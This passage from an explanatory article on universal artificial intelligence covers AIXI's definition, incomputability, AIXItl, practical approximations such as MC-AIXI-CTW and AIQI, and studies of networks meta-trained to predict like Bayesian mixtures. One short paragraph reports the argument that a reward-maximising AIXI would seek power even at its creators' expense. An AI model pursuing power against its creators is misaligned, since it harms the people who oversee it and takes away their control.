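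The last sum is the universal prior, except that the reference machine $U$ now gives each program $q$ the agent's actions as input. This sum totals the weights of the programs that reproduce all the percepts so far and then generate one particular future. The rest of the formula describes the planning, which multiplies each future's weight by its total reward and works backwards from the last cycle, averaging over percepts and choosing the best action at every step.

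AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore, because it explores whenever that raises its expected total reward. Suppose two programs fit the history, with odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter. Action A gives a reward of 1 under both. Action B gives 6 if the longer program is right and nothing otherwise. With one cycle left, B's expected reward is $6/9$, so AIXI takes A. With two cycles left, it tries B first, because the result reveals which program is right. If B gives 6, AIXI repeats it for a total of 12. Otherwise it switches to A for a total of 1. The expected total is $12/9+8/9$, or about 2.2, compared with 2 for taking A twice.

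Solomonoff's convergence theorem still holds for any fixed sequence of actions. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", due to Leike and Hutter, under which the agent strongly believes that departing from some arbitrary routine would end all reward forever. The agent therefore keeps to the routine and never learns that the belief is false. A badly chosen reference machine adds at most a bounded number of bits to a predictor's total loss, but there is no similar limit on how much reward it can make an agent lose. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly describes AIXI's optimality as an average: no agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though others may do better in particular environments.

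AIXI also pursues whatever reward signal it receives. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this would arguably lead it to seek power even at its creators' expense, and extends the theory to more general utility functions.

### Why acting is harder to compute than predicting

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine, using an argument similar to Putnam's diagonal argument. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, another program could simulate them and serve as an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent matches the simulation, and reward 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to predict the zeros, so the reward it expects from continuing to match the simulation would fall towards zero. But this environment is consistent with the whole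 history and has some fixed weight in AIXI's mixture, say $2^{-500}$, so the expected reward from deviating is always at least $2^{-500}$ of the maximum. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the simulation was correct.

A program's estimates can at least converge to Solomonoff's predictions, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) described AIXI's actions as limit-computable too. Over a finite lifetime, the values of the actions are limit-computable, but the choice between them may not be, because two actions can have exactly the same value. If the estimates are 0.71 and 0.69, then 0.7001 and 0.6999, no amount of further computing will show whether the values are equal or merely close. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best.

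An infinite lifetime causes another difficulty, because Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever, and determining whether a program will ever stop producing percepts runs into the halting problem. The definition also leads to odd choices. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no more rewards, the original agent takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward the agent receives, whether or not the environment later ends. This makes the agent limit-computable if it only has to be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, whereas with the original definition even a near-optimal agent is not limit-computable on some reference machines.

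Most of the incomputability comes from the mixture. If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is a computable probability distribution, a program can find a near-optimal action by searching far enough ahead. But the search may be very long. With two actions and two possible percepts in each cycle, looking 20 cycles ahead means considering $4^{20}$ futures, about a trillion.

### AIXItl

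Limiting the environment programs and then searching every future would give a computable agent, but a poor one. Hutter points out that in chess it would be guaranteed only to match players that search by brute force, and those play very badly in any reasonable time. His time-limited agent, AIXItl, searches over agents instead. In every cycle, each candidate program outputs an action and its own estimate of the reward it will collect from then on.

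A program could win any such contest by claiming a billion. Hutter therefore admits only programs with a proof that they never claim more than the universal mixture's expected reward for them. AIXItl has three limits: $l$ bits for a program, $t$ steps per cycle and $l_P$ bits for a proof. It works as follows:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its value.
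2. Keep the programs that these proofs cover, and discard any longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for up to $t$ steps. If a program does not finish, set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 3.

The optimality theorem is that AIXItl always claims at least as high a value as any program within the three limits. Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than all of them. This ranks agents by the value they can prove, which may differ from the reward they earn. If program A proposes a move worth 9 but can prove only that it is worth at least 2, and program B proposes a move worth 4 and can prove that it is worth at least 3, AIXItl follows B.

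The time per cycle is on the order of $t\cdot2^l$. With programs of up to 100 bits and a million steps each, choosing one action takes about $10^{36}$ steps, or about 40 billion years at $10^{18}$ steps a second. With 40-bit programs it would take about a second, but 40 bits is only five characters of ordinary text. Checking the proofs, which happens once, takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps, or about $10^{307}$ for proofs of 1,000 bits.

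The need for proofs excludes programs that act well but cannot be proved to do so. A neural network that plays chess very well could always give zero as its reward estimate, which is trivial to prove, but AIXItl would then not select it. Hutter suspects that good decisions usually come with some justification, though he concedes that this may not yield a provable estimate of reward. AIXItl may also switch programs mid-task, so a program must be able to continue a plan that another one began.

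With unlimited time, the values AIXItl claims can come arbitrarily close to the best value under the universal mixture, because programs can approximate that value from below. In this sense, AIXItl keeps AIXI's goal and full range of programs. But it is no more practical than Levin search. According to *From AGI to ASI*, such brute-force methods need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for equal steps in intelligence.

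### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents the first version of AIXI that could run in practice. This agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the mixture over programs with context tree weighting, using a separate tree for each bit of the percept, and replaces exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search.

To choose an action, the agent simulates hundreds or thousands of short futures. In each one, it favors actions that have done well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. It draws the percepts at random from CTW's predictions. Once a simulation leaves the part of the tree already explored, the agent chooses actions at random until it reaches a fixed horizon. It averages the total rewards for each first action and then undoes the changes that the simulated percepts made to CTW's counts.

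The test tasks were small, but the agent started without knowing their rules. In Tiger, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The reward is $-100$ for opening the tiger's door and 10 for opening the other. Listening has a reward of $-1$ and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, opening the likelier door gives an average reward of $-6.5$, but after two matching answers the average is about 6.7. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up.

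The table gives the resources the agent needed for near-optimal play. The last column gives its score when it uses a simpler planner instead of the tree search. This planner runs random simulations after each first action without building a tree.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | Without tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
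| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent matched or beat two other general-purpose learners on every task, but it needed a lot of experience. It took five million cycles to reach near-optimal play in Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck and two possible moves. Deep planning made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. Veness and colleagues suggest that an accurate model mattered more than planning in most of these tasks.

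The hardest test in "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent cannot see the maze. It receives 16 bits about nearby walls, visible ghosts, and the sight and smell of food, while the game has about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and its scores rose with both experience and search. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. This may be partly because its context was 96 bits deep and each cycle of Pac-Man takes 26 bits, so the model could use less than four cycles of history.

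Like AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW plans with an exact Bayesian mixture that favors simple models. But it gives up nearly all of AIXI's generality, because a context tree of fixed depth can represent very few of the environments that programs can. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. The agent also loses AIXI's built-in exploration, because the benefit of gathering information often comes after the planning horizon. Instead, it took random actions at a rate that fell over time.

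### Giving the agent better concepts

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) widens the class of models by letting CTW condition on the answers to yes-or-no questions about the entire history, instead of on the last few bits. A question might be whether the infection rate in some group exceeds a threshold. The agent selects a small set of useful questions, and CTW then computes an exact mixture over the models that use them.

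The agent was tested on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people, where it could vaccinate, quarantine or do nothing. Starting from 1,489 candidate questions, it learned to end outbreaks early, while two rival methods with the same questions did not improve. But it kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, with no further benefit. None of its questions gave it enough information to detect this. The agent can represent patterns far beyond those MC-AIXI-CTW can represent, but only if its designers have thought of the right questions.

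*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) describes an agent that can take new knowledge from a person while it is running and turn that knowledge into new candidate models. Its performance guarantee is relative to the best sequence of models available at each time. AIXI's mixture contains every computable model from the start. This agent uses a practical substitute for that universality, relying on a person to supply knowledge its models lack.

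### Agents without planning

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the search through possible futures. It keeps a mixture over environments and adds a second mixture over policies (rules for choosing actions). *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that the agent uses the second mixture to predict its own future behavior, then takes the action that would bring the most reward if it went on to behave as predicted. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people also make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

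The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on assumptions that later researchers found unjustified. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair the proof by having the agent occasionally take a random action, which guarantees only that it comes within some $\varepsilon$ of optimal. The proof also requires the mixture over policies to include the agent's own policy, which is circular because that policy depends on the mixture. The known solution uses a special kind of oracle that no ordinary program can replace.

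Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It predicts its total reward over the next $H$ cycles from the history and a proposed action, then usually takes the action with the highest predicted total. The true totals become known only $H$ cycles later, so AIQI uses several predictors in rotation, each trained only on totals that are already complete. If the predictors' mixtures include the true distribution of these totals, AIQI eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in every environment of its class. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can have this property for small $\varepsilon$. But AIXI can learn to act well by watching another agent's choices in some cases where AIQI cannot.

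AIQI-CTW, a computable version of AIQI, did better than MC-AIXI-CTW with the same computing time on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. It does no tree search, so it could run for 100,000 cycles of experience in that time, compared with 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW. MC-AIXI-CTW can still play these games optimally with far more computation. All three tasks come from the 2009 tests, and AIQI-CTW still uses CTW to predict, so the comparison shows a way to choose actions with less computation but no progress towards a richer mixture. A neural network could replace CTW in AIQI, but the proof would then apply only if the network predicted like a Bayesian mixture.

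## Why would a trained network predict like a Bayesian?

Suppose that each training sequence comes from a different source, drawn at random from a prior. The network with the lowest possible expected log loss is then exactly the Bayesian mixture over those sources, even though nothing in gradient descent refers to priors or posteriors. This procedure is called meta-training, and *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) sets out its Bayesian interpretation. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new source by reading the sequence. For simple sources, we can compute the mixture exactly and measure how close a real network comes to it.

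### What the training loss measures

Let $w_\nu$ be the probability of drawing source $\nu$. The network sees the sequence but isn't told the source, so its training sequences follow the mixture $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. If the network gives sequence $x$ the probability $\rho(x)$, its expected log loss is

$$\sum_x\xi(x)\log_2\frac{1}{\rho(x)}=\underbrace{\sum_x\xi(x)\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)}}_{\text{entropy of the mixture}}+\underbrace{\sum_x\xi(x)\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

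The entropy is the same for every network, so training can lower the expected loss only by reducing the divergence, which brings the network closer to the mixture. The divergence is the relative entropy between the mixture and the network. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of $\log_2(\rho/\xi)$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $\rho/\xi$, which is at most $\log_2 1=0$. The divergence is minus the first average, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when $\rho=\xi$.

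The probabilities of whole sequences determine the prediction for each next symbol, so a perfect network must also predict

$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\nu\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x_{<t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}\;\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The fraction is the posterior weight that Bayes's rule gives to source $\nu$ after the symbols seen so far. Nobody has to program this rule into the network, and the network does not need to store a weight for each source to make the same predictions.

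### A network that learns Laplace's rule

Suppose that for each training sequence, an experimenter draws a coin's bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and tosses that coin several times. Because each sequence uses a new bias, the weights can only encode a way to infer a bias from tosses, not the bias of any one coin.

Two tosses come up both heads a third of the time, both tails a third, heads then tails a sixth, and tails then heads a sixth. Among six million two-toss sequences, about three million begin with heads, and about two million of those continue with heads. The best prediction after one head is therefore a 2/3 probability of another, which has an average log loss of 0.918 bits. A network that predicted 1/2 would have a loss of 1 bit, and the extra 0.082 bits are its divergence from the mixture at that point.

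The mixture gives any particular sequence of $n$ tosses with $s$ heads the probability $s!\,(n-s)!/(n+1)!$. The probability that the next toss is heads is the probability of the sequence with one more head added, divided by the probability of the original sequence. This ratio is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule.

A different prior can change the predictions a lot. If every coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, then after six heads and four tails the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.76. Laplace's rule, which assumes a uniform prior over biases, gives 0.58. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on each of these priors and tested both on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the network trained on the two-bias prior lost 2.293 bits less than the other. The difference between the two exact Bayesian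 predictors was 2.290 bits.

### Four conditions

A real network will come close to the mixture if four conditions hold:

- Some setting of its weights gives the mixture's predictions.
- Training finds that setting, or one nearly as good.
- There are enough training sequences for their average loss to be close to the expected loss.
- The test sequences come from the same prior as the training sequences and are no longer.

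A network needs memory as well as size for a suitable setting to exist. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a predictor that ignores earlier symbols cannot in general converge to the mixture, however complicated a function it can represent. For some sources, we know that a suitable network exists. Feder and Urbanke report that Zhou and colleagues constructed a transformer that performs context tree weighting exactly, and that transformers with two or more layers can learn the task.

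Even when all four conditions hold approximately, the loss limits the divergence only on average. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a network very close to the mixture on average can still predict badly for sources with low prior weight.

### Prior-fitted networks

Meta-training is useful when a prior is easy to sample from but the posterior is hard to compute. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks for such problems. Each training step draws a function from the prior, generates a small dataset from it and hides some of the answers. The network learns to predict the hidden answers from the rest of the dataset. The trained network can then take a real dataset as input and make predictions without further training.

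The first test used Gaussian processes, a family of priors over functions. If the settings of the process are known, the posterior prediction has an exact formula. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones. On datasets of up to 2,000 points, its loss came closer to the optimum as it trained on more datasets.

When the settings are unknown, there is no exact formula to compare with. But the entropy term in the expected loss is the same for every predictor, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss is closest to the true Bayesian answer. By this measure the network beat two standard approximations. It was also more than 200 times as fast as one and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other, not counting training time.

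These networks output only predictions. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025), Reuter and colleagues trained transformers on a harder task, sampling from the posterior over a model's hidden parameters, and compared the results with samples from slow but accurate methods. One of their measures is how often a classifier can tell the two sets of samples apart, where 0.5 means that it can only guess, so lower scores are better. In one difficult scenario, the transformer scored 0.70 on one group of datasets, against 0.81 to 0.94 for several variational approximations, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. On another group it scored 0.77, slightly worse than the best variational method at 0.73. The transformer's samples were therefore competitive, though the classifier could still often distinguish them from those of the accurate methods.

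### In-context learning as inference

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their input, although nobody trained them on sets of examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model treats the examples as evidence about a hidden concept, here the pattern of a short biography.

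In their theory, every training document has one concept, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a source whose unseen state changes at random and affects which symbols appear. To predict a document well, the network has to infer its concept from the text so far. The same inference also works on a list of examples that share a concept.

But such a list looks unlike any training document. A biography rarely goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and this odd join might shift the exact mixture toward the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the mixture's best guess still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the joins can remove. For instance, if each example favors the right concept by 3 bits and each join removes at most 2, each example adds at least 1 bit overall, so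 20 examples shift the odds toward the right concept by a factor of at least a million.

The proof assumes that the model has already learned the mixture perfectly. To see what real networks do, Xie and colleagues trained several on about 10 million tokens of artificial documents with five concepts, then tested them on lists of up to 64 examples. With a 50-symbol vocabulary and the longest lists, the results were:

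| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on lists of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 1.35 | 96% |

The LSTM and the two larger transformers had nearly the same loss on documents but quite different accuracies on lists of examples, probably because such lists were so rare under the training distribution that errors on them hardly affected the loss. In-context learning failed entirely when the training documents all had one concept, since the model never had to infer which concept a document had.

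These results fit the Bayesian explanation, but accuracy is a weak test of it. As *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out, nobody knows the true posterior for natural-language tasks, so good answers could come from Bayesian computation, learned shortcuts or memorized templates. Stronger evidence requires tasks with a specified prior, so that the network's predictions can be compared with the true posterior.

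### Comparisons with exact predictors

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks with simple exact solutions, such as coins, three-sided dice and normally distributed numbers, and on four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They trained ten LSTMs for each task on sequences of 20 steps, and these networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the exact Bayesian solution. Networks limited to the last few observations did much worse, because they lacked the memory to represent that solution.

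Each of those sources stayed the same throughout a sequence. Genewein and colleagues used coins whose bias changes abruptly at unannounced times, so the predictor must infer both when the bias changed and what it is now. One of their priors puts a change at the midpoint of a sequence with probability one half and, if there is a change, treats each half the same way, and so on. This prior allows about $2\times10^{45}$ ways to divide a sequence of 256 tosses. Partition tree weighting, an exact algorithm, averages over all of them using a recursion much like that of context tree weighting.

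The best training runs of LSTMs and transformers nearly matched this algorithm on 10,000 new sequences, while a simpler recurrent network did slightly worse. Results varied between runs of the same network, which suggests that the network could represent a good solution but training did not always find it. When the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as a predictor that was given the time of each change.

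### Structure that the network has to discover

Feder and Urbanke's hardest source uses 16 symbols. Each symbol stands for a pair of values, one from a set of two and one from a set of eight, and each value depends only on the previous value from the same set. The symbols are matched to the pairs at random for each new sequence. A predictor that discovers the pairs has to learn only 58 independent probabilities, compared with 240 for one that treats the symbols as unrelated.

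The exact mixture includes all 259,459,200 essentially different assignments of symbols to pairs. By the usual regret argument, its total loss is at most 28 bits more than that of a predictor given the correct assignment. The table shows how much more each predictor was still losing per symbol after 1,024 symbols than a predictor given a complete description of the source.

| Predictor | Extra loss per symbol (bits) |
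|---|---|
| Exact mixture over paired sources | 0.038 |
| Two 8-layer transformers, trained longer | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Exact mixture that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two 2-layer transformers | 0.134 and 0.143 |

The small transformers do about as well as a Bayesian predictor that doesn't account for the pairs, while the large ones nearly match one that does. The large transformers also saw more training sequences, so their advantage could come from size, extra training, or both.

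Feder and Urbanke suggest why this source needs more layers. Attention, the part of a transformer that draws information from earlier symbols, can collect the counts a Bayesian would use, and later computations can turn those counts into a prediction. For an ordinary Markov chain, where the next symbol depends only on the current one, the counts of what followed the current symbol are enough. To find hidden pairs, the network has to compare what followed each symbol with what followed the others.

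Another test measures predictions made just after a symbol first appears. The sequence has no examples yet of what follows that symbol, but in one family of sources some symbols are common no matter which symbol comes before them, so the rest of the sequence still helps. In the hardest case, the transformer lost 0.012 bits more than the exact mixture, while a predictor that used only symbol frequencies lost 0.211 bits more. Copying what followed the symbol earlier cannot explain the transformer's result, because the symbol had not appeared before.

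### Belief states inside the network

Matching a Bayesian's predictions does not show that a network computes a posterior internally, as Feder and Urbanke acknowledge. Other researchers have therefore looked at the activations. To predict coin tosses, a Bayesian needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same internal state. Ortega and colleagues trained a 20-cell LSTM on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and found that its memory states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

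Mikulik and colleagues tested this idea by fitting maps between the LSTMs' memory and the quantities that a Bayesian would track. They could recover those quantities from the memory and make good predictions. They could not always reconstruct the memory from the quantities, probably because the LSTMs also remembered irrelevant details such as the order of the tosses. On the bandit tasks, however, it was often just as easy to recover a Bayesian's quantities from an untrained network, whose random connections preserve much of the input. Finding these quantities in a trained network's memory is therefore weak evidence that training put them there.

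For a hidden Markov model, the quantity to look for is the belief state, which *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) defines as the posterior distribution over hidden states given the symbols so far. With three hidden states, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Different histories give different points, which together form a pattern that we can calculate from the source alone. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), researchers have found these patterns represented linearly in both recurrent networks and transformers, meaning that a fixed weighted sum of activations gives each probability.

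A linear map is less likely to fit by accident than the flexible maps Mikulik and colleagues used. Belief states can also contain more information than the next prediction requires, since two of them may give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. But being able to read a belief state from the network does not prove that the network uses it to predict.

### Unfamiliar sources

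Poor predictions on unfamiliar sources do not by themselves show that a network has stopped being Bayesian, because a Bayesian with the wrong prior can also predict badly. Genewein and colleagues tested networks on flips of a coin whose bias changed from one segment to the next, with segment lengths drawn from a different distribution than in training. For one of the training priors, the networks made almost the same errors as the exact algorithm for that prior.

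Feder and Urbanke measured this effect in bits. They trained a transformer on 64 symbols that stand for pairs according to a fixed, known table, then shuffled which symbol stood for which pair in the test sequences. In one version of the test, after 1,024 symbols, the exact mixture was still losing 2.299 bits per symbol more than a predictor given the source, and the transformer 2.309. More symbols would barely help, because no source in the prior has shuffled symbols. A mixture that also included every possible shuffle would lose at most about 296 bits more in total than if it were given the right one, and the original mixture loses that much in about 130 symbols.

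In another test, the source changed partway through the sequence, although no source in training had done so. The mixture kept relying on evidence from before the change. Replacing both halves of the source should add 0.345 bits per symbol to the mixture's loss by the end of the test, twice as much as replacing one half. The transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits. The transformer's loss also stayed close to the mixture's throughout the recovery, which is more informative than the doubling because any predictor that handles the two halves separately and in the same way would show the doubling.

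In-context learning failed similarly with the artificial documents of Xie and colleagues when the examples came from five new concepts. The theorem assumes that the concept is one of those in training, so it gives no reason to expect success here. But without a comparison with the exact mixture, we can't tell how much of the failure came from the prior and how much from the network.

### Longer sequences

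Networks depart from the exact mixture on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Genewein and colleagues trained theirs on 256 tosses and tested them on up to 4,096. All of them fell further behind partition tree weighting as the sequences grew, although the LSTMs still predicted fairly well. Training never penalized errors after toss 256, so the networks' updating rule didn't have to work beyond that point. Part of the gap also arises because the prior depends on the sequence's length. In a sequence of 256 tosses, a change is most likely after toss 128, while in one of 512 it is most likely after toss 256.

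*Universal priors* (2026) describes a more orderly departure from Bayesian prediction. Its transformer estimates many unknown quantities from noisy data. At the training length, the transformer's answers are close to the exact Bayesian ones. At other lengths, they resemble those of a Bayesian who raises the likelihood to some power $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1/2$, for example, each observation counts half as much as it should, so after six heads in eight tosses Laplace's rule would give the next head a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.70.

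### Too few sources in training

If the training sources come from a fixed list, the exact mixture is a mixture over that list, even if the experimenter wanted the network to learn something more general. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied this with linear regression, where each task is a set of coefficients. A Bayesian who knows the list looks for the listed tasks that best fit the examples, while one who believes the coefficients could take any values estimates them directly from the examples. According to Feder and Urbanke's summary, the network changed from the first behavior to the second as the number of training tasks grew.

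*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) finds the same change by sampling from a network's implied prior. For a network trained on coin tosses, the method would start with no data, draw a toss from the network's prediction, feed it back as input, and repeat. The share of heads in a long run is then one sample from the prior over biases. For linear regression, 3,000 such runs showed that the implied prior moved from the listed tasks towards the full range of coefficients as the list grew. The posterior, recovered in a similar way from runs that began with eight examples, changed more sharply.

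When the list of training tasks is long, the network is therefore no longer Bayesian with respect to its actual training distribution. It has not fully minimized the expected loss, because of limited capacity or incomplete training. This helps on tasks outside the list, where the exact mixture would keep predicting as if the task were on it.

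## Can a network be trained towards Solomonoff induction itself?

Meta-training pushes a network towards the Bayesian mixture over the sources of its training sequences. We can therefore aim for the universal prior $M$ by feeding random bits to a universal machine and training a network on the output. We can draw approximate samples from $M$ by running random programs for a limited time, even though $M(x)$ itself can't be computed.

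Grau-Moya and colleagues were the first to train networks this way, in 2024. Their samples come from the truncated universal prior, since each program has to stop at some point. Some programs print fewer than the 256 symbols the network takes as input. Grau-Moya and colleagues fill the missing places with arbitrary symbols and exclude them from the loss, so the network learns only which symbol comes next, given that one does. The training target is therefore a normalised prior, which converges to the normalised version of $M$ as the limits on the programs rise. The network also converges to the normalised $M$ if it can represent the target and training finds the right weights, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic.

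### Programs in BrainPhoque

The programs are written in BrainPhoque, a variant of a tiny universal programming language called Brainf\*ck. A BrainPhoque program works on a tape of 200 cells, each holding a number from 0 to 16. Its seven instructions move left or right along the tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, print that number, and open or close a loop. For example, `+[.]` raises the first cell to 1 and would then print 1 forever, but each program runs for at most 1,000 steps.

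A random string of Brainf\*ck instructions often has unmatched brackets or long stretches that never run. BrainPhoque ignores surplus closing brackets, so every string is a valid program. It also draws each instruction only when the machine reaches it, which avoids generating code that the machine would skip.

Even so, only about one in 5,000 random programs prints anything irregular. Grau-Moya and colleagues collected these more interesting programs and fitted a simple model that samples each instruction based on the previous two. The model almost never follows an instruction that raises a number with one that lowers it, and it generates print instructions about twice as often as random sampling does. About 2.5 per cent of its programs are interesting, 137 times the original share. In the first version of the paper, however, the networks had not been trained on this richer data.

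### Why biased sampling keeps universality

Favouring some instructions changes the prior, but the new prior is still universal if $Q$, the biased probability distribution over streams of instructions, meets three mild conditions. $Q$ must be computable, it must give every finite string a positive probability, and the probability of the first $n$ instructions of any stream must shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

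The proof uses a program that reads the biased stream that follows it, converts the stream back into fair coin flips by arithmetic coding, and runs an ordinary universal machine on the flips. If this program has probability $2^{-300}$ under $Q$, dominance means that the biased prior loses at most 300 bits more than the ordinary one on any sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove the stronger result that the biased prior is exactly the ordinary universal prior of a different reference machine. Sterkenburg had already published a similar result.

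The condition that $Q$ be a true probability distribution matters. Suppose we gave each program of $\ell$ bits the weight $4^{-\ell}$, as Schmidhuber's speed prior does apart from its treatment of time. The resulting predictor would infinitely often assign a probability below one third to the actual next toss of a fair coin.

### Three families of data

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five kinds of network: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers, and recurrent networks with an added stack or tape for memory. Each came in three sizes, and the largest transformer had six layers. Every network saw 64 million sequences. Besides BrainPhoque output, there were two other families of training data, which made it possible to check the method on easier problems:

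| Training and test data | Compared with | Result at the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-memory Markov sources | CTW, which is exact | The large transformer matches CTW and the large LSTM nearly does |
| 15 algorithmic tasks | Correct answers | The large transformer is best by a clear margin |
| BrainPhoque output | A loose upper bound on the ideal loss | All networks beat the bound, and larger ones generally do better |

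The Markov sources came from CTW's own prior, with contexts of up to 24 bits, so CTW's predictions were the best possible. The large transformer's predictions nearly match CTW's on an example sequence. Plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst, the latter probably because they did not learn to use their tapes during training.

The algorithmic tasks included reversing a string, multiplying binary numbers and sorting. They come from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory needed to solve them. One network had to learn all 15 tasks at once from sequences of worked examples, and it was scored only on its predictions of the answers.

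Nobody could calculate the exact posterior for BrainPhoque output, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on the universal prior's loss. They took the program that had generated each sequence, removed instructions that made no difference, and counted $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, for each one left. For `+[.]`, this gives 11.2 bits. The true loss may be much lower, because other programs such as `>+[.]` print the same sequence and add to its probability. If a thousand equally long programs print a sequence, the true loss is about 10 bits below the bound.

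Beating this bound is still an achievement, since the networks were never shown the programs, but it doesn't show how close they are to the ideal. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a related objection to treating good compression as evidence of Solomonoff-like induction. Any sufficiently general predictor should exploit visible regularities, whether or not it weighs programs by length. The match with CTW is much stronger evidence of Bayesian prediction, but it covers a far smaller class of sources.

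A network can also do only a limited amount of computation before each prediction. Imitating 1,000 steps of a program could take about 1,000 layers, unless the network learns a shortcut. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by having a small transformer write out the steps as it goes. After training on random programs in a simple universal language, the transformer could run human-written programs, including one for binary multiplication. However, it receives the program as input, whereas a universal predictor has only the program's output.

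### Transfer and longer sequences

A network that had learned universal prediction should also do well on data from the other two families. Among the networks trained on BrainPhoque output, transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, though the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources, after being retrained on a version of BrainPhoque that prints only two symbols. The networks therefore learned some reusable patterns from the output of random programs, but the gains fall well short of universality, which Grau-Moya and colleagues say their experiments cannot guarantee.

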